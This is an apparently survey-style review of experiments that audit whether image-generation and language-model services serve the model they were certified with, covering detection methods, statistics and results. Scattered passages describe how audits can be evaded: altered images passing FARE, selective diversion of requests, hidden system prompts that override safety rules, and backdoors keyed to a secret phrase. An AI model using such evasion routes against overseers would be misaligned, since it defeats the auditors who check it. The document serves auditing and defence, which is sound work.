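These counterexamples train the network to accept only a narrow range around the certified images, and aren't meant to imitate real substitutes. Because of the second kind, if the provider normally compresses its pictures, the auditor has to collect them in compressed form, or FARE will reject pictures from the certified model.

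The verifier sets the threshold using another 10,000 certified images that the network didn't see in training. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier chooses a threshold that about 100 of these images would fail.

Yao and Juarez removed the parts of FARE one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate, with Stable Diffusion as the certified model.

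| Version of FARE | Images from other generators | Images from other Stable Diffusion versions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.5% | 92.6% |
| Without the residual filter | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Without patches | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| Without the slightly altered patches | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| Without blurred, noisy, compressed and cropped images | 65.8% | 72.1% |
| Without either kind of counterexample | 1.0% | 1.6% |

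Random guessing would reach 1%, so FARE learns almost nothing useful from genuine images alone. Six existing methods also did poorly when restricted to certified images, with none averaging more than 18.4% in any group of model swaps.

### FARE's results

Yao and Juarez tested two kinds of deviation, one where the provider swaps the model and one where it keeps the model but runs it more cheaply. All figures are for single images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

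| Certified model | Deployed instead | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 face generators | The other 11 | 99.4% |
| Five versions of Stable Diffusion | Generators from a large public collection | 99.5% |
| StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 | The same generators with different training | 96.4% |
| Five versions of Stable Diffusion | The other four versions | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Four-bit weights | 98.3% |
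| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Six-bit weights | 86.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5 sampling steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 sampling steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |

FARE detected swaps between unrelated generators almost perfectly. Among Stable Diffusion versions, the detection rate was lowest for the swap from version 1.4 to 1.5, at 85.9%. When the auditor had certified version 3.5, the newest, and the provider served an older one, FARE detected the swap in about 96% to 97% of the images.

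Reducing the number of sampling steps is the hardest change in the table to detect, and a provider might well choose it. Halving the steps from 20 to 10 cut the time per image by 46.5% and the estimated energy by 42.3%, while a measure of how well the picture matches its prompt fell only from 0.296 to 0.280. Cutting to five steps saved 71% of the time, but the match score fell to 0.241 and FARE flagged nearly every image.

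At a detection rate of 80.9%, about one image in five goes undetected. That is a serious weakness for someone who depends on a single image, but much less serious for an auditor of the whole service. If a provider halved the steps for everybody, an auditor who checked ten images would expect about eight flags, compared with one flag per hundred images from an honest provider.

FARE handles quantization better than AuthPrint did. On StyleGAN3, a close relative of the generator in AuthPrint's tests, it caught 92.6% of images made with six-bit weights. Yao and Juarez left out eight-bit weights, saying that these are a common default and usually preserve image quality, but that is also why a provider would be most likely to use them. They also only simulated the compression, rounding the weights but running the model as before, so the tests measure how visible the change is but don't show that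 it saves computing resources.

FARE also did well with varied prompts, where AuthPrint had failed. Its prompts for Stable Diffusion came from DiffusionDB. With prompts from the same collection, AuthPrint had accepted more than 80% of substitutes' images. FARE probably did better because the residual filter removes much of the content that makes such pictures differ. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the picture sizes and pairs of versions were different.

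In another test, Yao and Juarez trained FARE and set its threshold on one category of prompts, such as animals, and then used prompts from all the other categories. FARE detected between 97.7% and 99.3% of images from other Stable Diffusion versions. They report only detection rates for this test. A detector that flagged every image of an unfamiliar subject would also score highly, but it would wrongly reject many images from the audited model. An auditor who expects users' prompts to differ from its own would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

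FARE needs much less data than AuthPrint. The main experiments used 100,000 training images, but 1,000 were enough to reach 99.3% on the face generators. For the Stable Diffusion versions, 10,000 images gave nearly the same result as the full set, while a few thousand gave noticeably worse results.

### Single images and small batches

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a busy service, which in the earlier example would wrongly reject 10,000 images a day. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more swaps. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced FARE's detection rate for swaps between Stable Diffusion versions from 92.6% to 62.4%.

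The verifier can recover most of this loss by judging a few images together. Yao and Juarez averaged the scores of five images from the same deployment and set a new threshold using batches of certified images. At the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate rose from 62.4% to 98.3%, and with ten images it reached 98.8%. Using the highest of the five scores instead of the average gave a rate of 97.2%. Averaging works because the random differences between images partly cancel out, while a shift that affects every image remains. Averaging five independent images reduces the random scatter by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

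Every image in these batches came from a substitute model. If a provider diverts one request in five to a substitute, a batch of five contains no substitute images about a third of the time, and in the other batches any genuine images lower the average. Yao and Juarez also tested batches only on swapped models, though batches would probably help detect halved sampling steps too.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to set precisely. With 10,000 certified images, the threshold for a 0.1% rate depends on the tenth-highest score, and Yao and Juarez calculate that the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. The problem may be worse for batches, which their calculation doesn't cover. If the batches don't overlap, 10,000 images make only 2,000 batches of five, so the threshold would depend on the second-highest score.

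### Prompts chosen to reveal the model

The café prompt worked well for AuthPrint although nobody had designed it to tell models apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that do this in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*. They look for prompts on which the certified model sometimes draws one subject and sometimes another. They first blended the internal representations of "corgi" and "bagel" in different proportions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 began to switch between the two subjects when the blend was 35% bagel, while a model called Dreamlike Photoreal kept drawing corgis up to 60%. At 50%, Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore draws sometimes a corgi and sometimes a bagel, while Dreamlike Photoreal always draws a corgi.

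To set up the check, the model's owner, who has access to its weights, adds eight tokens to an ordinary prompt to bring it close to such a boundary. A user sends this prompt to the service ten times, and another AI model judges how many of the pictures still show the original subject. The service passes if its pictures split between showing the subject and not showing it at least as evenly as the owner's own ten did. Average accuracy over five open models was 96%, but a quarter of the substitute models for Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed.

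This check needs only ten images and no trained detector, but it has no fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose the certified model splits evenly on the chosen prompt, but the owner's ten pictures came out six to four. An honest service would then fail about one time in three, because ten pictures often split less evenly than that. Zhao and colleagues recorded no such failure, but with five models they had few chances to see one. A verifier could fix this by collecting more pictures and comparing the two shares as in the number-picking example.

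### Known swaps and unknown services

In the AuthPrint and FARE experiments, the researchers knew which generator had made each image, so they could count every error. The detectors did not see the substitutes during training, which makes the results more convincing than those of a classifier that learns to separate two known models. Still, each detection rate is an average over substitutes the researchers picked, and another substitute might resemble the certified model more closely. Yao and Juarez also compared settings such as patch size on the same swaps for which they report results, so rates for new substitutes could be somewhat lower.

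Both papers include tests in which a dishonest provider alters a substitute model's images to make them pass. None of the altered images passed AuthPrint while its details stayed secret. Of the images that FARE had detected, fewer than 1% passed after alteration if they also had to look almost the same as before. Without that requirement, 78% passed in one group of tests, even though no brightness value could change by more than 2.5% of the full range. These results cover only the attacks that Yao and Juarez tried.

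All the generators in these experiments are openly available, and the researchers collected the certified images themselves, so the condition of honest certification was met automatically. Yao and Juarez did not test FARE on a commercial service because the provider might change the model without giving a version label that outsiders can verify. An experimenter then couldn't tell a correct alarm from a false one.

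Two other projects did use commercial services, for related tasks. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that make the claimed model draw something unexpected while other models draw what the prompt describes. The search needs only ordinary access to the official service, so it also works for closed models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The paper reports more than 90% accuracy and also tests the method on third-party platforms that resell access to image models. Its main scenario excludes fine-tuned versions of a model, on the grounds that a platform would gain little by serving one. An auditor would care about such versions because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the audit measured.

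Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, sent 200 pictures to six image-editing models through commercial services and asked each model to reproduce them exactly. A deliberately simple classifier, given the original picture and a single output, identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Two methods that used only the output were right 22% and 37% of the time. The models leave recognisable traces, but Hill tested how well six different models can be told apart, which is easier than detecting that one of them has changed slightly since its audit.

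## Experiments comparing language models with a trusted reference

A few words of text provide much less evidence than an image, so most tests of language models combine the answers to many requests. If the model's weights are public, the verifier can run its own copy and collect as many reference answers as its computing resources allow.

### Counting matching tokens

Gao and colleagues treat the task as a two-sample problem. The verifier sends prompts from a fixed set to the service and to its own copy of the model, with the same settings, and has to decide whether the two samples of answers come from one distribution. Looking for identical answers gets nowhere, because long answers almost never repeat. The test instead scores the similarity of two answers *y* and *y′* by counting the positions, up to a maximum length *L*, at which they have the same token:

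$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

Statisticians call such a similarity score a kernel. From it the verifier estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the certified model *P* and the deployed model *Q*:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

The first term is the average number of matches between two answers from the certified model, and the second is the same average for the deployed model. The third term uses one answer from each. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With this kernel, the formula adds up the squared differences between the two models' token probabilities at each position:

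$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\bigl(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\bigr)^2.$$

The test therefore detects a change in how often some token *v* appears at some position *i*, but not a change that only recombines the same tokens, as in the aspirin and bleach example.

Suppose the prompt asks for the weather in three words, each word is one token, and the verifier has three answers from each side.

| Reference copy | Service |
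|---|---|
| cold and wet | mild and dry |
| cold and dry | mild but dry |
| cold and wet | mild but wet |

The three pairs of reference answers have 2, 3 and 2 matches, an average of 7/3. The three pairs of service answers have 2, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 5/3. The nine mixed pairs have seven matches in total, an average of 7/9. The estimated distance is

$$\tfrac73+\tfrac53-2\times\tfrac79\approx2.44.$$

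A permutation test shows whether 2.44 is unusually large. If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the verifier pools the six answers, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recalculates the distance each time. Of the 20 ways, only the original grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped reach 2.44. The next-highest value is 1.33. The p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so the verifier can't reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. No set of answers this small could give a lower p-value. With four answers from each side, there are 70 groupings, and the p-value can fall to about 3%. For larger samples, the verifier uses a random selection of groupings, such as 1,000. If there are several prompts, it counts matches only between answers to the same prompt.

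### What the matching test detects

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues compared quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a reference, the same model at full 32-bit precision. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. For each prompt, they collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens from the reference and ten from the altered version. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

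The median conceals large differences between models. The table gives the detection rate for each altered version.

| Certified model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
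| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, the test flagged the 8-bit version hardly more often than it would flag an unchanged model. It was also poor at detecting 16-bit weights. A test that counted only identical answers did far worse. On the Wikipedia prompts, it flagged the altered versions about 5% of the time, as the theory of repeated outputs predicts.

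The choice of prompts also matters. The test detected an 8-bit model in 11% of trials when it used only English fragments, but in every trial when it used only French or only Spanish ones. Gao and colleagues found no pattern of creative tasks being harder to test than constrained ones such as writing code, though they had expected one because creative answers vary more. A verifier that doesn't know which prompts will reveal a change can spread its requests over many prompts. Detection improved as the number of prompts rose, with ten answers still collected for each.

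The test often detected even brief fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, then compared it with the original on Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, or 42 small updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were all code. Ordinary answers can therefore reveal some hidden changes, but this experiment adjusted the whole model, and someone planting a backdoor would try to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

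Different models split text into tokens differently, so the test compared characters instead when checking for model swaps. It detected every swap between unrelated models in a pool of 13, but sometimes missed swaps within the Llama family. When the much cheaper Llama 3.1 8B replaced the certified 70B version, the test detected the swap 53% of the time. Many services return text without token boundaries, so a verifier often has to compare characters, which also makes subtler changes harder to detect. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens reduced the detection rate for 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised it to nearly 100%.

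The test also detected a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, in at least 97% of trials. A verifier that hasn't exactly matched the service's temperature could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is different.

### Ranking one answer among many

Sending the same prompt ten times costs money and could reveal to the provider that someone is testing it. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead send each prompt to the service once and collect 100 answers to it from a local copy of the model.

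The local copy then scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely and records the rank of the token the answer contains. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3, or about 0.69. An answer that always uses the most likely token scores zero.

If nothing has changed, the service's answer is one more draw from the distribution that produced the other 100. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among theirs, with ties broken at random, so its percentiles over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A changed model may tend to choose tokens to which the reference gives lower probability, in which case the percentiles cluster near 1.

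To measure the bunching, the verifier sorts the *n* percentiles, *r*<sub>(1)</sub> to *r*<sub>(n)</sub>, and compares them with evenly spaced values. This is the Cramér–von Mises test:

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

If four prompts have percentiles of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, they are spread about as evenly as one could expect, and the result is 0.02. Percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% alarm threshold of roughly 0.46.

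Zhu and colleagues tested the method with 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and answers of at most 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests answered by the altered model from none to all and averaged the detection rate over these shares. A test that detected the altered model whenever it answered more than 36% of requests, and never otherwise, would score 0.64, while one that raised only false alarms would score 0.05.

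| Altered model | Rank test | Token-matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that overrides safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights, but both easily detected hidden system prompts, which would matter much more to a safety auditor. The rank test was also better than the matching test at detecting fine-tuning on 500 examples, whether the examples were harmless instructions or harmful answers. Both tests used 100 requests to the service, but the rank test used 10,000 reference answers. A verifier with a fast local copy may not mind the extra computing, since only requests to the service incur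 fees and risk exposing the verifier.

The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting. One service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place, and the matching test flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the matching test's flag rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. But the rank test only works for models whose weights the verifier can run, and the researchers didn't try it against a provider that knows the method.

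### Classifiers, identity questions, benchmarks and log probabilities

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compares sample tests with simpler ways to check a model. Its main challenge was quantization to eight bits.

| Method | What the verifier does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a network on 10,000 texts from each version | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Identity question | Asks the model what it is | Answers give the model family and developer, but rarely the right size or precision |
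| Benchmark | Compares scores on standard tests | Most differences are about as small as the variation between runs |
| Token-matching test | Compares samples, as Gao and colleagues did | Detection under 20% for smaller models; better for two 70B models if every answer is substituted |
| Exact comparison | Makes the model always choose its most likely token | No exact match between the services and the local copies on 100 prompts |
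| Log probabilities | Compares the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gives to its tokens | The clearest signal, but it varies with hardware and software |

The classifiers failed only on quantization. In earlier work that used the same approach, classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time when the models were unrelated, and about 80% of the time when they were larger and smaller versions of one model. Each classifier classifies one text at a time, so it has very little to learn from when a quantized model's texts look almost like the original's.

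Asking a model to identify itself is an easy check to defeat. When the researchers added a system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, the models often repeated the claim, though some contradicted it. Even a truthful answer wouldn't distinguish the 4-bit version of a model from the full version, because both have the same name.

Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The 8-bit version scored higher than the original on a set of difficult science questions. Some small models lost more accuracy, so a benchmark can catch a badly degraded substitute. But a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on the setting.

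The token-matching test failed to detect partial substitution. When an 8-bit model answered 20% of requests in place of the full-precision 70B model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The low detection rates for small models are consistent with the wide range that Gao and colleagues had measured, from 6% for Gemma to 79% for Llama 3 8B.

Log probabilities contain more information than sampled answers because they show the verifier the model's token probabilities directly, with no need to estimate them from repeated answers. But the values also differed between unmodified copies of the same model, especially for the first few tokens, when the researchers ran them on two types of Nvidia processor and with different versions of the serving software. The researchers prefer this method because the signal is sensitive, but they didn't measure how often a test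 based on it would catch a substitute or raise a false alarm. The test also can't be run on every service, since four of the 11 they surveyed in March 2025 returned no log probabilities.

### One-word answers from closed models

When a model's weights are secret, the developer's own service usually has to be the reference. Comparing a reseller's outputs with it can reveal that the reseller is serving a different model. But if the developer changes the model, the reference changes too, and the comparison does not detect the change. To check the developer, an auditor has to compare current answers with ones stored when the model was certified. Any method that builds a profile of the reference in advance allows this.

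*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) builds such profiles from one-word answers. Its ten tasks include naming a random number, a favourite colour, an animal, a city and the result of a coin flip. Each task is given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 combinations. Most models answered each combination 30 times, and expensive ones 15 times. Models are poor at choosing at random, and they differ in which answers they favour. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

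Bruckner compares two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average *M* of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_yP(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_yQ(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The distance between two models is the average result over the 40 combinations. The median distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.14 rather than 0 because small samples differ by chance. The median distance between answers from two different models was 0.46.

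These figures are better suited to detecting a different model than a slight change. If the verifier in the number-picking example records only whether each answer is 7, the drop from 40% to 30% gives a divergence of 0.008. But the median divergence between two halves of the same model's answers to a single task in one language was 0.075, about nine times as large.

To measure accuracy, Bruckner compared each of 165 models with itself and with the other 164. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. They were 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 requests, and 23.3% with only one. All 326,000 answers in the study cost $34.44, and an audit with 240 requests costs at most a few cents. A 7.3% false-alarm rate is too high to justify accusing anyone, but a verifier could use this method to pick out services for a closer look.

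Most of the 27,060 comparisons between different models involved unrelated ones, which are easier to tell apart than relatives. For about 60% of the models, the most similar profile belonged to a model from the same family. The chance that a different model showed a larger distance than the genuine one fell from 97% to 88% when the reference answers came from another provider of the same model. Bruckner excluded models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, because their one-word answers follow a much longer computation. Bruckner also did not measure how profiles shift over several months.

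### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A model's random choices are sensitive to settings such as temperature. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, uses facts instead, because a model that has memorized an obscure number tends to repeat it whatever the settings. A typical question is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, for which the answer recorded from GPT-5.4 was 126 °C. The recorded answer can be wrong, as long as the reference model repeats it and other models often don't.

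In a test with four models, other models matched the reference's answers to common questions 78% to 96% of the time, so these questions hardly distinguished the models. On the most obscure questions, the reference repeated its earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time. On questions near the boundary between common knowledge and guesswork, the reference repeated its earlier answer 84% to 93% of the time, while other models agreed with it only 44% to 79% of the time.

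The verifier first asks the reference model to propose obscure facts in up to 15 fields, such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. It asks about each fact repeatedly with different settings and keeps the questions with stable answers. It can also drop questions that a small model answers the same way. It then asks the reference the remaining questions once more and measures how often the answers differ from the stored ones. The verifier takes the 99% upper confidence bound on this rate as the highest error rate it will accept from an honest service. Finally, it asks the service the same questions and flags it if at least that many mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time at that error rate.

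Fang and colleagues used 317 questions for GPT-5.4, and the reference gave inconsistent answers to about five of them (1.6%). The upper bound on this rate is then about 4%, or 13 mismatches, and the alarm goes off at about 20. Using the upper bound instead of the measured rate makes false alarms rarer, but it can also let a provider's small changes go undetected.

The researchers tested 16 commercial endpoints, treating each in turn as the claimed model. The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms on the 16 honest services, or on 28 honest services in a later round with new questions. With only 44 honest tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

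Upgrades, in which a more expensive model answers under a cheaper one's name, were harder to detect, and the method missed 13 of 85. A stronger model has much of the same knowledge as a weaker one, so many of its answers match. When flagship models answered the questions for GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, only 17% to 21% of their answers were mismatches, compared with 72% to 79% when GPT-4.1-nano answered the questions for flagship models. Fang and colleagues leave upgrades out of their main results because a reseller has little reason to substitute a better model, but an auditor would still count an upgrade as a deviation.

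The method also passed all nine services that ran four-bit or eight-bit quantized versions of the claimed models. That is useful to a customer who only wants to know which model the provider uses, but it makes the method unsuitable where the certificate covers numerical precision.

Detecting partial substitution required more questions. With two rounds, the method detected a cheap substitute 95% of the time if it answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the minimum share was 22% to 55%. These figures come from replaying stored answers in random mixtures.

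Preparing 3,696 questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total, and the verifier can reuse them as long as the reference model stays the same. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67. The method also worked when the researchers changed the format, for instance by rewriting the questions as ordinary requests or sending them one at a time. In each of four such tests, it caught all ten substitutions with no false alarms.

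### Setting the number of queries in advance

Zhang and colleagues also ask models for random choices, but request short strings as well as single digits. They designed their method, IRIS, for gateways, services that pass requests on to many different models. A classifier uses 179 features of each string, such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs of repeated digits are, to estimate the probability that the claimed model wrote it. A lower probability makes the answer more suspicious.

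Before it sends any requests to the suspect service, the verifier uses models it already knows to work out how many it will need. It measures how often an honest service would look more suspicious than a substitute when each has given *m* answers. This error should fall exponentially:

$$\text{error}(m)\approx e^{\,a-Im},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{a-\ln\delta}{I}$$

answers bring it down to a target *δ*. The trial run, with at most four answers per service, supplies *a* and *I*. Suppose the error is 20% with one answer and 10% with two, so that each further answer halves it. Six answers then bring it below 1%. Because the trial run tends to be slightly optimistic, the method uses cautious estimates of both constants.

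Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The classifier identified the right model 93% of the time from a single string of 16 binary digits, and 99.8% of the time from eight strings. In another test on these models, they set the number of queries separately for each pair of models, with an average of about nine. This met the accuracy target for 87% of the pairs, compared with 73% when every pair received the same number of queries.

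A further experiment used answers from 17 commercial and open models to imitate gateways that secretly sent 30% of requests to another model. With 80 queries, the test caught 85% of these gateways on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The test still caught 78% when the substitute model was missing from the classifier's training data. The estimated share of diverted requests was typically off by about four percentage points.

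The 85% applies to 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed and substitute models. The researchers set aside the other 54 as too hard, mostly because the two models were closely related or the claimed model had no distinctive patterns in its outputs. If the test had missed every substitution in those 54 pairs, the average over all pairs would be 68%.

IRIS needs relatively few answers for each audit but more for preparation. When Fang and colleagues ran the published code, they collected 720 short answers from each model to train and calibrate IRIS, and 64 for each audit.

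### Constructed and real substitutions

As in the experiments on image generators, the researchers knew which model had produced each answer, so they could count every error in the test results. This is impossible for a commercial service that keeps its model secret. When Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, for example, they relied on the simulations as evidence that their test rarely flags an unchanged model.

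In practice the provider chooses the substitute, and a cheaper model related to the certified one is a natural choice and hard to detect. The 53% rate for Llama 3.1 8B in place of the 70B version, or the 54 pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside, may therefore be a better guide to practice than the averages. Most experiments with mixed services also assigned requests to the substitute at random. A real provider could choose which requests to divert by customer, time of day or type of prompt, and a verifier whose requests all went to the certified model would then see no change.

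Honest services in these experiments were also unusually similar to their references. Zhu and colleagues compared two copies of the same model on different types of Nvidia processor. At a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, the rank test flagged 6% to 9% of these comparisons and the token-matching test flagged 8% to 14%. Commercial services differ from their references in more than the processor, and a verifier that accepts many settings as honest loses some power to detect substitutes.

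The tests rank differently from one study to another. The rank test did better than the token-matching test in most of Zhu and colleagues' trials, but the token-matching test did far better on Zhang and colleagues' random strings once it had eight answers. When Fang and colleagues tried several methods on 16 honest services, the token-matching test wrongly flagged one, IRIS flagged four, and their own method flagged none. Four false alarms in 16 would be extremely unlikely if the 1.7% rate from the original IRIS experiments also applied there. A verifier therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on honest copies of the model it wants to check, rather than rely on a published rate.

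## Experiments on detecting small changes over time

Some false alarms arise because the verifier's copy of a model runs on different hardware or software from the service. A verifier can avoid these by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones. The verifier then needs no weights or trusted copy, and can look for much smaller changes, such as a few steps of fine-tuning. A pass shows only that the service still behaves as it did when the verifier began recording its answers, so recording should begin at certification.

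### Why an unchanged model gives varying results

For each possible next token *i*, a language model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here *T* is the temperature. When *T* is near zero, the token with the highest logit gets almost all the probability, and at exactly zero the model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Commercial services often give different answers, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation.

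*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. If a processor adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078.

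A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage quoted by Willison, names changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, as the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent outputs. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this variation from differences that appear when the hardware or software changes. A commercial service can have both, since it may send successive requests to different processors.

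The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the rest of the answer diverged. The researchers ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared.

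Providers can remove much of this noise with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt them. If the hardware and software also stay fixed, a verifier who has the weights can rerun the model and check that the outputs match exactly. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical tests will remain necessary where providers use several kinds of processor or their own software.

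### Tracking log probabilities

Log probabilities fluctuate for the same reasons. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probability of each likely next token moved up and down around a steady average. Their method, log-probability tracking, tests whether that average has changed.

The verifier sends "x" to the service several times, for example ten, and requests one token of output with its log probabilities. Later it does the same again. Services return values only for the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them, so a token may be missing from some responses. The verifier then fills in the lowest value in that response, because the missing one can't be higher. For each of the *K* tokens that appear in at least one response, it calculates the average log probability before and after. The test statistic is the average gap:

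$$S=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{before}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{after}}\right|.$$

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 in the first ten responses and −0.53, −1.54 and −2.33 in the next ten. The gaps are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, so *S*, their average, is 0.04. Whether 0.04 is large depends on the noise. If single values vary by about 0.1, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.04 between two sets of ten responses, but if they vary by 0.01, it would produce a gap of only about 0.004.

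As in the token-matching test, a permutation test on the pooled responses settles this, without assuming any particular shape for the noise.

One token can be enough because fine-tuning or quantization typically alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its response even to an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, performed only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x". The test relies on these weight changes, so it might detect a backdoor planted by retraining, but not a separate filter that reacts only to a secret phrase.

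The method is limited mainly by access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but only 164 (23%) returned them. The method can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that creates 58 altered versions of a model. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 versions. The alterations range from slight to severe:

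- ordinary fine-tuning, with 1 to 512 training steps of one example each;
- low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the weights, with the same numbers of steps;
- pruning, which sets between 0.1% and 100% of the weights to zero;
- random noise added to every weight.

The training examples were real conversations with GPT-4. Similar models already write much like this, so the resulting changes are hard to detect.

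Chauvin and colleagues compared their method, log-probability tracking, with the token-matching test and with a small benchmark of 100 algebra questions, on which the verifier compares accuracy question by question. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each side. For log-probability tracking, they mixed the test prompts with other requests to imitate the noise on a busy server.

| Method | Area under the detection curve | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost per year |
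|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
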